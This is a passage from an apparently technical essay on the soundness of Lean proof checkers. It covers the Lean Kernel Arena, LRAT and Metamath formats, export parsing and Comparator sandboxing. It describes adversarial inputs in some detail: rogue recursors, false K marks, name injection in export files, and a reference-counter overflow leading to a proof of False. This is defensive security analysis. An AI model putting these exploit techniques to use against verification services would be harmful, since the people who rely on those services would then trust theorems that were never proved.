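The Lean Kernel Arena settles such questions one file at a time. Breitner opened it in January 2026, and by late February it had five checkers. On 28 November it listed 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL and in the typesetting language TeX. Some entries are variants of the same program. The checkers run on 277 test files, of which they should reject 97 and accept 150. The other 30 have no agreed answer.

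The ranking sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. The Mathlib file is 5.9 gigabytes, and checking it takes the official kernel 34 minutes and the fastest checker about one minute. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and crashes and timeouts count as declining. Eleven of the 36 entries, including the official kernel, gave the expected answer on all 247 files that have one. The official kernel now rejects the files built from the Collatz exploit and the equality bug.

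The 30 undecided files are corner cases with no known effect on soundness. Nine test the failure of transitivity and its consequences, including a second version of the failure that involves quotients. Another ten concern eta, the rule that a structure equals the structure rebuilt from its own fields. For example, a pair *x* equals the pair of *x*'s first and second components. The open question in these ten is how far a kernel should search for chances to apply the rule.

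The official kernel changes, so treating it as the specification does not settle these cases. Version 4.35.0 and a development build from 14 November give different results on nine of the 30, counting two on which the older version times out.

The Arena is very useful to people who write checkers, but it cannot define the language. A finite list of examples leaves infinitely many files undecided, and a new checker can match all 247 answers and still accept a false proof that nobody thought to test. LangSec's advice is to derive a recognizer from a grammar or prove that the two match, and both require a definition of the language.

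### Does undecidability matter?

One can argue that this is harmless, because a checker may reject a correct proof or run out of time on it, provided that it never accepts an incorrect one. A checker that always stops also recognizes a decidable language, namely the set of inputs it accepts within its limits. Undecidability is then a property of Lean's ideal rules, not of any program people run.

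Experience with ordinary mathematics supports this. In Buzzard's thread *subject reduction* (2022), Sébastien Gouëzel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Mathlib's contributors had never needed to work around the problem, although he later allowed that it might have happened unnoticed. He was frustrated instead by proofs that took half a second to build and ten seconds for the kernel to check. Carneiro called the issue "merely theoretical" and a low priority.

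Jon Sterling, who has built three proof assistants, agreed that the practical harm was small but defended a stricter standard. He argued that when a comparison fails, users should be able to tell whether the mistake is theirs or the kernel's, and that they cannot do so if the kernel is not meant to implement definitional equality reliably.

The participants also discussed repairs. One was to stop the kernel from evaluating recursion over accessibility proofs, but then many recursive functions would no longer compute by definition. Another was to treat those proofs as ordinary data, exempt from proof irrelevance. Chris Hughes tried this, but an equation for the Fibonacci numbers that he wanted to hold by definition still didn't. Carneiro argued that any repair would have to give up something, since recursion of this kind can simulate a Turing machine.

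Sterling's worry about blame is more serious when money depends on the verdict. If someone submits a correct proof for a bounty, the official kernel may accept it when another checker does not. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that Carneiro's checker accepts none of the 97 invalid files but wrongly rejects seven valid ones, including five performance tests and a 1.5-gigabyte file called `navier-stokes-euler`. Wrongly rejecting a proof is the safe kind of error, but it makes a second checker less useful, because a rejection might mean either a bad proof or a limitation of the checker. Short files that demand long computations can also tie up a public checking service. A time limit prevents that but makes the verdict depend on the speed of the machine.

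A more fundamental problem with the reply is that a failed comparison does not always end in rejection. In Lean's kernel, it sometimes only sends the computation down a different branch, and both exploits built on the equality bug relied on such a branch. After the comparison failed, the kernel left out an induction hypothesis in one exploit and permitted data extraction in the other. Each exploit also needed the cache to return a positive result for the same comparison at another point.

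Undecidability is harmless only if every "yes" from the kernel is correct and no mistaken "no" can lead to a false theorem. To ensure the second condition, the kernel's developers have to check every place where it does something other than reject after a "no".

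## Making the language of proofs smaller

Lean's kernel has to do the computation that Lean proofs leave out. A proof format can instead require the proof to include every step, so that the checker only has to compare each step with a rule. This makes valid proofs easier to recognize, but longer. Existing proof formats fall at many points between these extremes, and results from them give some idea of the drawbacks of following LangSec's first rule.

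### Hints instead of search

The cleanest comparison comes from SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. If it can, the solver prints values for the variables, which anyone can check. If it can't, the solver has to supply a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four conditions, called clauses, that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy together:

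```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

The proof first derives *x* and then a contradiction. Here it is in DRAT, the format that solvers have long used, and in its successor LRAT. The number 1 stands for *x*, and a 0 ends each list.

```
DRAT      LRAT
1 0       5 1 0 1 2 0
0         6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first DRAT line lists *x* as a consequence but includes no justification. To confirm it, the checker assumes that *x* is false and looks for clauses with only one option left. Clause 1 forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so *x* must be true. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) points out that a single step in a real formula can take thousands of such deductions. The paper's LRAT format numbers each new clause and lists the clauses that justify it in the order of use, so the checker follows the list without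 searching. The first LRAT line above numbers *x* as clause 5 and cites clauses 1 and 2.

LRAT's grammar has no nesting, so a finite-state machine can recognize its syntax. To decide whether a proof is valid, the checker also has to look up earlier clauses. A few steps add a clause that doesn't follow from the others but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For each of these, the checker has to scan the formula once.

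Nobody needs to trust the program that supplies the hints. Usually a fast, unverified tool reads the DRAT proof, searches for the hints and writes an LRAT proof for a verified checker. If the tool makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof.

*Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016) objected that hinted proofs can become extremely long, exponentially so in the worst case, and called this a "fatal drawback". Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also expected that solvers would slow down considerably if they wrote LRAT themselves. In practice, the results have been better. For the theorem about points in the plane in *Happy Ending* (2024), the solver CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof straight to a verified checker as it worked, with little overhead and no large files to store. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026),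 checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than CaDiCaL needs to find it.

Programmers can still write a faulty checker for a simple format. Philipp found that the LRAT checker lrat-check accepted a final contradiction even when its hints did not support it or were missing. It therefore wrongly verified that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The DRAT checker drat-trim read −010 as an octal number, −8, so it found a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

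A simple proof language helps most when proving a checker correct. Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers for several formats. The Isabelle definitions and proofs took 1,408 lines for LRAT and 14,624 for the richer logic that program verifiers use. The verified LRAT checker is also about twelve times as fast as lrat-check.

### Substitution on a stack

Metamath, which Norman Megill developed in 1990, applies the same principle to mathematics in general. Its main library, set.mm, derives mathematics from the usual axioms of set theory. A Metamath proof is a list of instructions for a stack machine whose basic operation is to replace the variables in an earlier axiom or theorem with expressions.

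Suppose that a file contains these two rules:

```
a1:   P → (Q → P)
mp:   from  P → Q  and  P,  infer  Q
```

The theorem is that *b* → *a* follows from the hypothesis *h* that *a* holds. The proof adapts an example from *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019). The sign ⊢ marks statements that the checker has derived or may assume.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, with the top on the right |
|---|---|
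| Push *a* | *a* |
| Push *b* → *a* | *a*, *b* → *a* |
| Push *a* and *b*, then apply a1 | *a*, *b* → *a*, ⊢ *a* → (*b* → *a*) |
| Push *h* | *a*, *b* → *a*, ⊢ *a* → (*b* → *a*), ⊢ *a* |
| Apply mp | ⊢ *b* → *a* |

To apply a1, the checker takes *a* and *b* off the stack, substitutes them for P and Q, and pushes the result. The rule mp has two variables and two premises, so the last instruction removes four entries. The first two set P to *a* and Q to *b* → *a*. The premises of mp then become *a* → (*b* → *a*) and *a*, which the checker compares symbol by symbol with the other two entries. They match, so it pushes Q, which is now *b* → *a*. That is the theorem's conclusion and the only thing left on the stack, so the checker accepts the proof. If the second instruction had pushed *b*, the first premise would have become *a* → *b*, and the checker would have rejected the proof.

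This is essentially the whole algorithm, apart from a test that keeps certain variables distinct. If a proof uses the same expression twice, the checker can store it and push it again, as *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) describes. By 2019 people had written 17 Metamath checkers in almost as many programming languages.

But Metamath is so simple that its checkers don't check everything soundness depends on. They treat formulas as strings of symbols. If someone defining a logic forgot to require brackets, False → False → False could mean either False → (False → False), which is true, or (False → False) → False, which is false. A proof of the first would count as a proof of the second. The main library requires brackets, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a set of grammar rules is ambiguous. Definitions are also a risk, because Metamath treats each one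 as a new axiom. Only one of the 17 checkers tested whether definitions were harmless.

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to fix this. It stores formulas as trees, so brackets don't matter, and it has real definitions, which a proof must unfold explicitly. These features make the language slightly larger, but the people who write the axioms no longer have to guard against two soundness risks. The checker also counts the theorems it has verified and lets a proof cite only those, a test the toy checker with circular proofs lacked.

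Carneiro regards the proof file as "untrusted in the strongest sense". He imagines a competition to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in which strangers submit proofs in bad faith, or machine-learned proofs gigabytes long. The organizer writes the axioms and the theorem in one file, and contestants submit only the proof file, which can't add axioms.

Checking time is usually proportional to the length of the proof file. In the worst case Carneiro describes, a theorem's statement takes up much of the file, and the checker applies the theorem many times, rereading the statement each time. Even then, the time grows only with the square of the file's length, whereas a few lines of Lean can require a computation that no computer could finish.

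### A checker for an adversary's proofs

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to build the smallest useful checker for proof-carrying code. They assumed that an adversary could study the checker and its compiler, then design a proof to exploit any bug in either. They used LF, a logic with dependent types like Lean's but no inductive types.

A user of their system has to trust 2,668 lines. Of these, 1,865 state the axioms and define what it means for a program to be safe on a Sparc processor. The other 803 are C code, of which only 167 check types and compare terms. More than half the C code, 428 lines, is a parser, and it reads only the trusted axioms and definitions.

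Proofs bypass this parser and arrive as a graph, written as a numbered list of nodes. There are ten kinds of node, and each node holds at most three numbers, so the checker never has to parse a formula written by an adversary. Each repeated part of a proof appears once, and other nodes point to it, which prevents the file from growing exponentially.

The team also left out type reconstruction, which works out arguments that people omit because they are obvious. Twelf, the larger system in which they developed their proofs, uses about 5,000 lines to do this, and the problem is undecidable. Without type reconstruction, somebody has to write out every argument. When Twelf filled in the arguments automatically, 1,700 lines of trusted definitions became 11,000, too many for a person to check. The team avoided this by rewriting the definitions by hand, which added only 124 lines.

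The C code calls no library functions, since a proof might exploit a bug in one. It uses only two system calls, one to read input and one to exit. The compiled program has about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a patient person could compare them with the source code and find anything a malicious compiler had inserted.

Even this team made an exception for arithmetic. Proofs about programs contain many 32-bit numbers, and each would take 32 symbols to write in binary within the logic, so Appel and colleagues added 55 lines of C that confirm individual facts such as 456 + 25 = 481. They estimated that this saved millions of lines of axioms. The numbers have a fixed size, so the checker doesn't need a library for large integers like the one involved in Hanson's exploit. This exception is the best argument I know of for *some* built-in computation, because the team was trying hard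 to keep the checker small.

### What belongs in a kernel

Lean's kernel is much larger. Van Doorn (2025) put it at roughly 20,000 lines and external checkers at 6,000 to 8,000, but warned that some of this might be wrong. For HOL, Appel and colleagues cite a 1994 reference kernel of about 750 lines. In HOL, a calculation is a chain of inference steps, and numbers and inductive types don't need their own rules.

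A few days after the Collatz file appeared, Paulson argued that this difference explains the bug. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's joke comparing postulating what one wants to theft, and deriving it to honest toil. In HOL and Isabelle, the derivation takes place outside the kernel and starts from a few axioms. To obtain an inductive type, one turns its definition into an operation on sets and takes the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. For a recursive function, one picks an ordering with no infinite descent and proves by induction along it that the function exists. Even arithmetic on binary numerals consists of proved facts.

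Lean's types can depend on values, and this explains why its kernel is so large better than proof terms do. A list of length 2 + 2 has to be acceptable where a list of length 4 is needed, and Lean's kernel allows this because it can compute the sum. If somebody constructed addition outside the kernel and only proved that 2 + 2 = 4, users would have to insert a conversion in each such place. HOL's users don't have this problem because its types don't contain numbers in this way. Paulson blames proof terms because only systems that store proofs seem to need so much in the kernel, but Metamath stores every proof in full and its checkers do almost nothing. He says he is not sure why dependent type theories don't derive recursion from something simpler, and guesses that the reason is technical.

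The reasons for having these features in the kernel are therefore convenience, shorter proofs and speed, and they are stronger for some features than for others. Large-number arithmetic saves an enormous amount of writing, as it did for Appel and colleagues. Nested inductive types save much less, because a program can translate them into simpler types.

Lean 3 did this translation outside its kernel. In *kernel extension*, Breitner (2024) started a discussion about doing so again. Arthur Adjedj suggested that Lean 4 had moved the translation into the kernel for performance. Breitner replied that the particular problem Adjedj had found described in the old code's comments should no longer arise. Carneiro recalled that the Lean 3 translation was "both buggy and incomplete", which did not threaten soundness because the kernel checked its output. He wanted nested types out of the kernel, but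 warned that adding new computation rules after removing them could make evaluation run forever.

That October, 21 months before the Collatz file, Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where someone would find a soundness bug, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Adjedj agreed, and pointed out that the kernel never checked the types of the recursors it generated. He proposed adding that check in case a programming mistake produced a bad recursor.

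### Shrinking Lean's logic

In 2026 Lean's developers began simplifying the logic itself, under a plan called the Kernel Logic Renovation (issue #14977 in Lean's public tracker). Breitner says the plan is meant to make it easier to write a checker. According to de Moura, Adjedj had submitted several of the changes by 15 October, and Breitner was reviewing them. Neither de Moura nor Breitner, whose account is from December, says that the developers have merged any part of the plan.

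One related change, #14582, did land, and it makes the language smaller. It appears in the release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.34.0, which was still a release candidate in August. With this change, the kernel rejects an inductive type that refers to itself with parameters other than its own. Previously, the kernel could miss such references in the arguments it dropped when translating nested types, and the same gap caused bug #14576. The change has a lower number than the plan, so it was already in the tracker when the plan was filed.

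Removing a feature from a language takes coordination when others have already written checkers for it. Whenever the official kernel changes, Breitner has to make the same change in con-leche, a verified checker he created, and repair its correctness proof. Adjedj is working on even simpler kernels.

In *Inductive constructions*, Johnson (2022) reported rebuilding all the inductive types in Lean's core file from three: the empty proposition, the natural numbers and dependent pairs. He asked why the kernel needed general rules for the rest. In August 2026 Breitner announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that can rebuild any inductive type Lean accepts from five basic types: equality, quotients, a type with one element, dependent pairs and the natural numbers.

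The kernel's own translation turns the tree that contains a list of trees into two types that refer to each other. Carneiro showed in the 2024 discussion that these can then be merged into a single family of types, with a label that selects either trees or lists of trees. Breitner's tool translates this family into the basic types and generates proofs that the result follows the original type's computation rules.

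The tool doesn't change the kernel. Lean can't simply replace inductive types with the tool's output, because the built-in rules work by computation, while the tool provides them as theorems that a proof has to cite. Breitner wrote it for people who want to verify a checker, who can use the constructed types to show that the built-in rules are harmless.

### Facts the file need not state

Some of the export format is unnecessary even if Lean's logic stays the same. The *Inductive Types* chapter of the Lean reference manual explains that Lean derives a type's recursor from the type and its constructors, but the export file also includes the recursor, its computation rules and various facts about them. A checker that trusts these entries gives an attacker more data to falsify.

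One such entry marks a recursor as "K-like". Vaishnav (2025) explains the idea with a proposition whose only constructor, `mk`, takes no arguments. Since Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, any proof of this one equals `mk`. When the kernel evaluates a recursor on an unknown proof, it can replace the proof with `mk` and continue.

A hostile file could put this mark on the recursor for the natural numbers. A checker that accepted the mark might then replace 1 with 0, which leads to a proof of False in the same way as confusing `true` with `false`.

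The Lean Kernel Arena includes files with false K marks and a file that gives the wrong number of fields for a constructor. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker, written from scratch in Rust, that works out the K property and the computation rules instead of relying on the file. The checker rejects all of these files. It accepts none of the Arena's 97 invalid files, though it declines two. It checks Mathlib in 36.8 minutes, about a tenth longer than the official kernel, and uses 37% less memory.

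LRAT hints are redundant too, since a checker could find the clauses by searching, but they are safe because a wrong hint only makes a step fail. A K mark is dangerous if the checker acts on it without testing it. The bug in lrat-check shows how easily a programmer can make hints dangerous by forgetting to test whether they led to a contradiction.

Hints don't help with recursors in the same way. A checker can confirm an LRAT step much more easily than it can find one, but to confirm a recursor it more or less has to build its own. That requires the intricate code that went wrong in Lean's official kernel. The copy in the file is still useful, because the checker can compare it with its own recursor and reject the file if they differ.

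### What the smaller languages cost

The table compares checking times. The figures for SAT solvers come from *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) and describe typical problems. The others are individual measurements on different machines.

| Format | How the checker confirms a step | What it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAT | Searches for clauses that apply | Typical solver proofs | About twice the solving time |
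| LRAT | Follows a list of clauses | Typical solver proofs | Negligible next to the solving time |
| Metamath Zero | Substitutes and compares | Over 34,000 proofs from set.mm, originally 34 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| LF graphs | Checks types, evaluating functions where necessary | 4.2 million nodes | About 10 seconds on a 1 GHz PC |
| Lean export | Checks types, with all of Lean's computation rules | Mathlib, 5.9 GB | 34 minutes for the official kernel, about 1 minute for the fastest |

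According to *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), Metamath Zero's record still stands. Per megabyte, Metamath Zero is about 60 times as fast as Lean's official kernel, but less than twice as fast as the quickest Lean checker. The comparison is rough because Lean's export format is wordy and Carneiro rearranged the Metamath library to suit his checker before timing it. But Lean checkers differ in speed more than thirtyfold on the same file, so much of the official kernel's slowness must come from its implementation. For ordinary mathematics, the smaller language's main advantage is predictable checking time.

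A smaller proof language makes more work for whoever writes the proofs. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), which describes a language model trained on Metamath, notes that Metamath's low-level steps make proofs longer and give the model more chances to go wrong.

Breitner's project in the summer of 2026 suggests how much work it would take to spell out Lean's computations. He had Claude modify the checker nanoda so that it justified everything it did in a simple set theory with its own small kernel. For example, whenever it evaluated a term, it had to prove that the old and new terms denoted the same set. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use. The proofs about sets were large, and the checker often had to infer types again to supply a justification.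 He calls this extra work the "certification tax".

Philipp had better results with z3, the solver that many program verifiers use. The agents modified it to record its reasoning in steps with LRAT-style hints. Checking 3,726 of its answers, along with the last stage of the translation that produced the questions, took 1,345 seconds. The original verification took 1,405 seconds, so checking roughly doubled the total time. The format leaves some routine computation to the checker, such as putting polynomials into a standard form. The agents chose the format's steps to cover the programs they tested, so other programs might need steps that the format lacks.

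File size may be the harder limit for Lean. De Moura wrote in October that one Lean project already exceeded 50 million lines and that people were proposing libraries of more than a billion. He said the current way of using external checkers would not scale to projects this large, and he wants binary export formats and checkers that recheck only what has changed. A format that recorded every computation would make the export files even larger, whereas removing nested types from the kernel would leave most of them about the same size.

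## Checking the whole file before the kernel uses it

A Lean checker can't fully follow LangSec's second rule, because only the kernel can check whether a proof is correct. But before the kernel starts, the checker can check the syntax, the numbering and the shape of every object, and reject malformed files. Whether it does depends mostly on the kind of file it reads.

### Two ways into a checker

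Lean compiles each source file to an .olean file. When another file imports it, Lean maps the .olean file into memory, uses its objects in place, and follows the pointers between them, so there is almost nothing to parse. This makes large libraries quick to import, but it also means that Lean uses the input without ever recognizing it, and makes fewer checks than even a shotgun parser does.

In Hanson's thread about the negative natural number, Henrik Böving compared this with attacks on ordinary programs such as browsers, where an attacker has to work hard to get chosen data into memory where the program will use it. Böving estimated that this takes half the effort of writing an exploit that runs arbitrary code, and said that any verifier that imports .olean files "is giving this away for free by design". He had expected the first such attack on Lean to be a clever trick with pointers, and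 suspected that nobody had built one only because few Lean users had both the skill and the inclination. Now that AI models are good at finding bugs, a shortage of skilled people is poor protection. Böving expects Rocq to have the same weakness, since its kernel also assumes that its objects came from the proper constructors.

The other way in is through an export file. The checker reads text and builds every object afresh.

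| | .olean file | Export file |
|---|---|---|
| How one object refers to another | By a pointer | By the number of another entry |
| What a bad reference does | Leads the kernel to whatever is at that place in memory | Fails when the checker looks it up |
| Hash codes | Stored in the file | Calculated by the checker |
| Work before checking starts | Almost none | Parsing every line |

Some program still has to load the .olean file to write the export file, and a hostile .olean file could take over that program. Type Checking in Lean 4 nevertheless says that nobody has to trust the exporter. That is right, provided the exporter runs where it can do no other damage, because a hijacked exporter can then only write a different text file, which the checker treats as hostile anyway. If the text contains a correct proof of the right theorem, the proof is valid even if a hijacked exporter wrote it.

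In the discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, Snir Broshi pointed out that the checker's parser arguably belongs to the trusted code, because it could change the meaning of a theorem. If the parser confused two names, the kernel might correctly check a different theorem from the one intended.

### Comparator, step by step

Even a perfect parser and kernel don't protect a user who has misread the statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The build succeeds, lean4checker reports no errors, the list of axioms contains nothing unusual, and Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute proposed an official tool that would compare each submission with a reference statement written by the person who wants the proof.

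Mario Carneiro added in the same thread that checking whether an .olean file is well formed is useless on its own, since the file could be empty. He also looked for holes in SafeVerify, which already compared statements. SafeVerify trusted whatever the submission imported, so an attacker could put malformed declarations in an imported file. Worse, an imported file can contain code that runs as soon as a checker loads it.

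Comparator is the official tool that Lean's developers went on to build, originally for AI mathematics competitions. The user writes a file called `Challenge.lean` that states the theorem, usually with `sorry` for its proof. The submitter supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use. Reservoir's *Comparator* gives the steps, which in outline are:

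1. Build the challenge in a sandbox.
2. Export the compiled challenge to text, again in a sandbox.
3. Build and export the solution in the same way.
4. Check that everything the theorem's statement depends on is identical in the two exports.
5. Check that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. Replay the solution's declarations through the Lean kernel.

Building the solution is the riskiest step because tactics and metaprograms are programs, and the build runs them. Inside the sandbox, the build can read the whole file system, but it has no network access and can write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files. The submission therefore can't edit `Challenge.lean`. It can tamper with compiled files in the build directory, but Comparator has already exported the challenge by then. If the submission replaces the compiled definition of addition,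 the replacement appears in its own export, and step 4 finds the difference. Rute's 1 + 0 = 0 fails at the same step because its plus sign refers to a different definition. Comparator also requires that nobody has compiled the submission beforehand, since an earlier build outside the sandbox could have changed the challenge itself before Comparator exported it.

Step 4 always covers the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially. For instance, the kernel recognizes addition of natural numbers by its name and uses fast built-in arithmetic for it. If a submission could attach that name to a different function, the built-in arithmetic would disagree with the definition, which might allow a proof of False.

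The kernel starts checking the submission only in step 6, after Comparator has parsed the export and compared the statements and axioms. A proof checker can't follow the second rule much further than this.

Comparator runs the kernel inside its own process. Reservoir defends this by arguing that the worst an exploit could do at this point is make the kernel accept a bad proof, and that the same exploit would work on a kernel in a separate process. This argument is convincing about the kernel's verdict, but less so about the safety of the computer running it. Lean's release notes describe a bug in the 32-bit counter that records how many references an object has. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, make the official kernel use an object after releasing its memory, and extend this to a proof of False. In other software, attackers have often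 used this kind of fault to take control of the whole process, which could then do whatever the user's account allows. Rebuilding objects from text removes malformed objects from the input, but it doesn't fix bugs in the runtime that builds them.

Böving wanted to run the replay in a separate process, but said in January that Lean's reference counting made this difficult. His model is the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers split a service into several processes and give each one as few privileges as possible. He was also uneasy about write access to `/dev`, which the current instructions still allow, and asked for suggestions for narrower permissions. The instructions also include a workaround for a flaw in the sandboxing tool that Linux 7.1 is expected to fix.

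Comparator can also let the submitter fill in a definition, such as a number greater than 37. The documentation requires an additional check of these answers, possibly by a person, because a correct kernel and a faithful export don't rule out trivial ones. If the challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the organizer expects True or False, the submitter can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence trivially.

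Comparator is also useful for grading homework. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a homework grader rebuilds students' declarations in a sandboxed process, exports them and replays them through the kernel, so that it doesn't have to rely on its first reading of the homework.

### A standard command

Comparator takes some setup because the sandboxing tool and the exporter are separate programs, and the exporter must match the project's version of Lean. Lean 4.35.0 added a simpler command, `lake check`, which de Moura announced in October 2026. It exports a development and rechecks it with `leanchecker`, which he describes as the official kernel "without all the baggage around it".

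The whole process, including the kernel, runs in a sandbox. This covers the gap in Comparator's argument about running the kernel in its own process. Users can turn the sandbox off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. `--paranoid` adds the four other kernels and a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. If something corrupts memory, this version is meant to stop instead of silently returning a wrong answer. Dullien recommended the same approach for weird states in general.

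De Moura doesn't mention a challenge file in his announcement. Without one, `lake check` can check that users' theorems follow from their definitions, but not that the definitions are the ones they intended. Rute's 1 + 0 = 0 would pass, because it is true when + is defined as multiplication. `lake check` therefore suits people rechecking their own work or a library whose statements they have read. Someone judging a stranger's entry for a prize still needs Comparator.

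### Names with spaces in them

Both tools rely on the export format, whose basic design is about ten years old. *Low level format* (2016), a document from the time of Lean 2, describes a file of numbered names, universe levels and expressions that is "easy to parse and process". Names are hierarchical, so each entry adds one part to an earlier name. The older text format for Lean 4 kept this scheme. The term `Nat.succ Nat.zero`, which is the number 1, looks like this:

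```
1 #NS 0 Nat
2 #NS 1 zero
3 #NS 1 succ
0 #EC 2
1 #EC 3
2 #EA 1 0
```

Name 0 is the empty name, so `Nat` is name 1. Names 2 and 3 extend `Nat` to `Nat.zero` and `Nat.succ`. Expressions are numbered separately. Expressions 0 and 1 are the constants `Nat.zero` and `Nat.succ`, and expression 2 applies `Nat.succ` to `Nat.zero`.

The designers were careful with strings that occur inside proofs. Reservoir shows that the format wrote each string as a list of hexadecimal bytes, so "hi" became `68 69`, and no character in the string could be mistaken for part of the format. But the format wrote names as bare text, even though it uses spaces to separate fields.

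In December 2025, people could not export Mathlib correctly because a feature for documentation notes had begun to create declarations whose names contained spaces. TongKe Xue ran into the problem when trying to check Mathlib with the external checker nanoda. In *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr* (Xue, 2025), Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, told Xue that the library had two names that differed only in their white space, and that the exported file did not distinguish them. Bailey added that no version of the exporter could handle Mathlib properly, because the format had never allowed for such names.

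Nanoda rejected the file. The error message suggests that its parser was adding expression 18610 as a new expression when the same one was already stored as number 18597. That would happen if the parser had merged the two names, because expressions that differed only in those names would then be identical. Bailey said that a runtime check intended to prevent this kind of problem was "doing its job". A parser without such a check might have accepted the duplicate and treated the two names as one.

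Nobody meant any harm here, but an attacker can choose names too. A line break inside a name would presumably have ended the entry early, and the checker would have read the rest of the name as a new entry, as in SQL injection. The injected entry wouldn't necessarily have produced a false proof, since an attacker can also write the export file directly and the checker must already handle any line it contains. The greater danger is that a user reads a theorem about one definition when the kernel has checked a theorem about another.

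The JSON format that replaced the old one puts text in quotation marks and has a standard way to escape quotation marks and line breaks within that text, so a name can contain any character without changing the file's structure. When Rute asked in January 2026 what the checkers in the Arena would read, Breitner answered that it would be exported proofs in the new format, which "safely encodes strings".

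### Files a checker must reject

Bad files are harder to get than good ones. In March 2025 Aaron Hill, who was writing the checker rpylean with Julian Berman, asked for some in *Negative lean kernel tests*. Bailey explained that the exporter works from code that Lean has already accepted. Making a bad file therefore requires editing a good one or getting around Lean's checks. Berman and Hill ran nanoda's tests on rpylean, then disabled all its functions for checking declarations. Only two tests failed, so a program that checked almost nothing could pass most of them. Bailey thought this was partly because some of the tests were about settings, such as which axioms to allow.

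Bailey also listed faults that a test suite ought to cover, including variables without binders, projections with a field number that is too high, and environments that use a name twice. The Lean Kernel Arena now has tests for most of the faults on his list, judging by the tests' names.

Seven of its small tutorial files reuse a name. Suppose a file defines `P` as True, proves `P`, and then defines `P` again as False. Each declaration is fine when the checker reaches it. But if the second definition replaces the first in the checker's table, the table then contains a theorem stating `P`, which now means False. In February 2026, Breitner's own miniature kernel did not check for duplicate names, as he admitted.

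Other files contain recursors that should not exist. The proposition False has no constructors, and its proper recursor derives anything from a proof of False. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "extra-rec"* describes a file that adds another recursor, `rogue`, to the same group, with False itself as its type. If the checker adds `rogue` to its environment because the file lists it, `rogue` is a proof of False. The checker must itself compute which recursors False should have and reject any others.

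A programmer might do this by grouping the file's recursors by type, using a field called `all`, and then comparing each group with the correct recursors. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "orphan-rec"* defeats this repair by leaving the field empty, so the rogue recursor belongs to no group and is never compared. Both files are 21 lines long. A file named `orphan-ctor` appears to be a similar attack using a constructor. As with the false K marks, these attacks work only because the format includes something the checker could derive, in this case the recursors.

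The Arena also has two files that test the UTF-8 encoding of strings, one valid and one invalid, which differ in size by only 0.3 kilobytes. No checker accepts the invalid file, but three wrongly reject the valid one. The suite needs both because a parser that refused every unusual string would still correctly reject the invalid file.

In the November results on the Lean Kernel Arena's main page, no checker accepts either rogue recursor, but some checkers still make the rarer mistakes. Rpylean accepts a file called `inductive-forged-all`, whose name suggests a false entry in the same `all` field. Two other checkers accept an inductive type with an undeclared universe variable, the first item on Bailey's list.

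According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures and reports them all as rejections. Treating a crash as a rejection is right in practice, but in a test it means that a checker can get full marks on a bad file without detecting what was wrong with it.

### Files a checker should accept

Two other tests contain files that checkers should accept, according to the tests' descriptions. The exporter always numbers its entries 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the format's specification requires only that the numbers be integers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-index-out-of-order"* contains six lines in which universe level 2 comes before level 1. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "sparse-name-index"* skips some numbers.

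Five of the 36 entries, nanoda and four programs from the con-leche family of verified checkers, decline to process both files. Of the four additional kernels that come with Lean, only lean4lean accepts both.

Strictly speaking, accepting such files doesn't break LangSec's fourth rule, against tolerating malformed input, because the files are well formed under the specification. In the Arena, the checkers that accept the two files are following the specification, and the five that decline them accept less than it allows.

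The problem is that the specification lets entries have any numbers, a freedom that the official exporter never uses. The author of a checker therefore has to decide what to do about a number in the billions, or about two lines that define the same number. The test's description allows programmers to assume that the numbers are "approximately dense", so that they can store entries in an array, but "approximately" is too vague to be a rule in a grammar. One checker might stop at a gap of a thousand and another at a gap of a million, and both authors could say that they had followed the description.

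LangSec's first rule, to make the language smaller, offers a better solution. If the specification required consecutive numbers, a checker would only have to compare each entry's number with a counter, and nobody who uses the official exporter would notice. The merged names in Mathlib also favor strictness, since a check on the numbering and novelty of entries seems to have caught them. The five checkers that decline irregular files already behave as if the specification required consecutive numbers.

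### Faster formats for larger libraries

All this parsing takes time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* is a 5.9 GB file with 112.1 million lines. The fastest checkers read the same JSON, though, so the format can't be the main reason the official kernel is slow.

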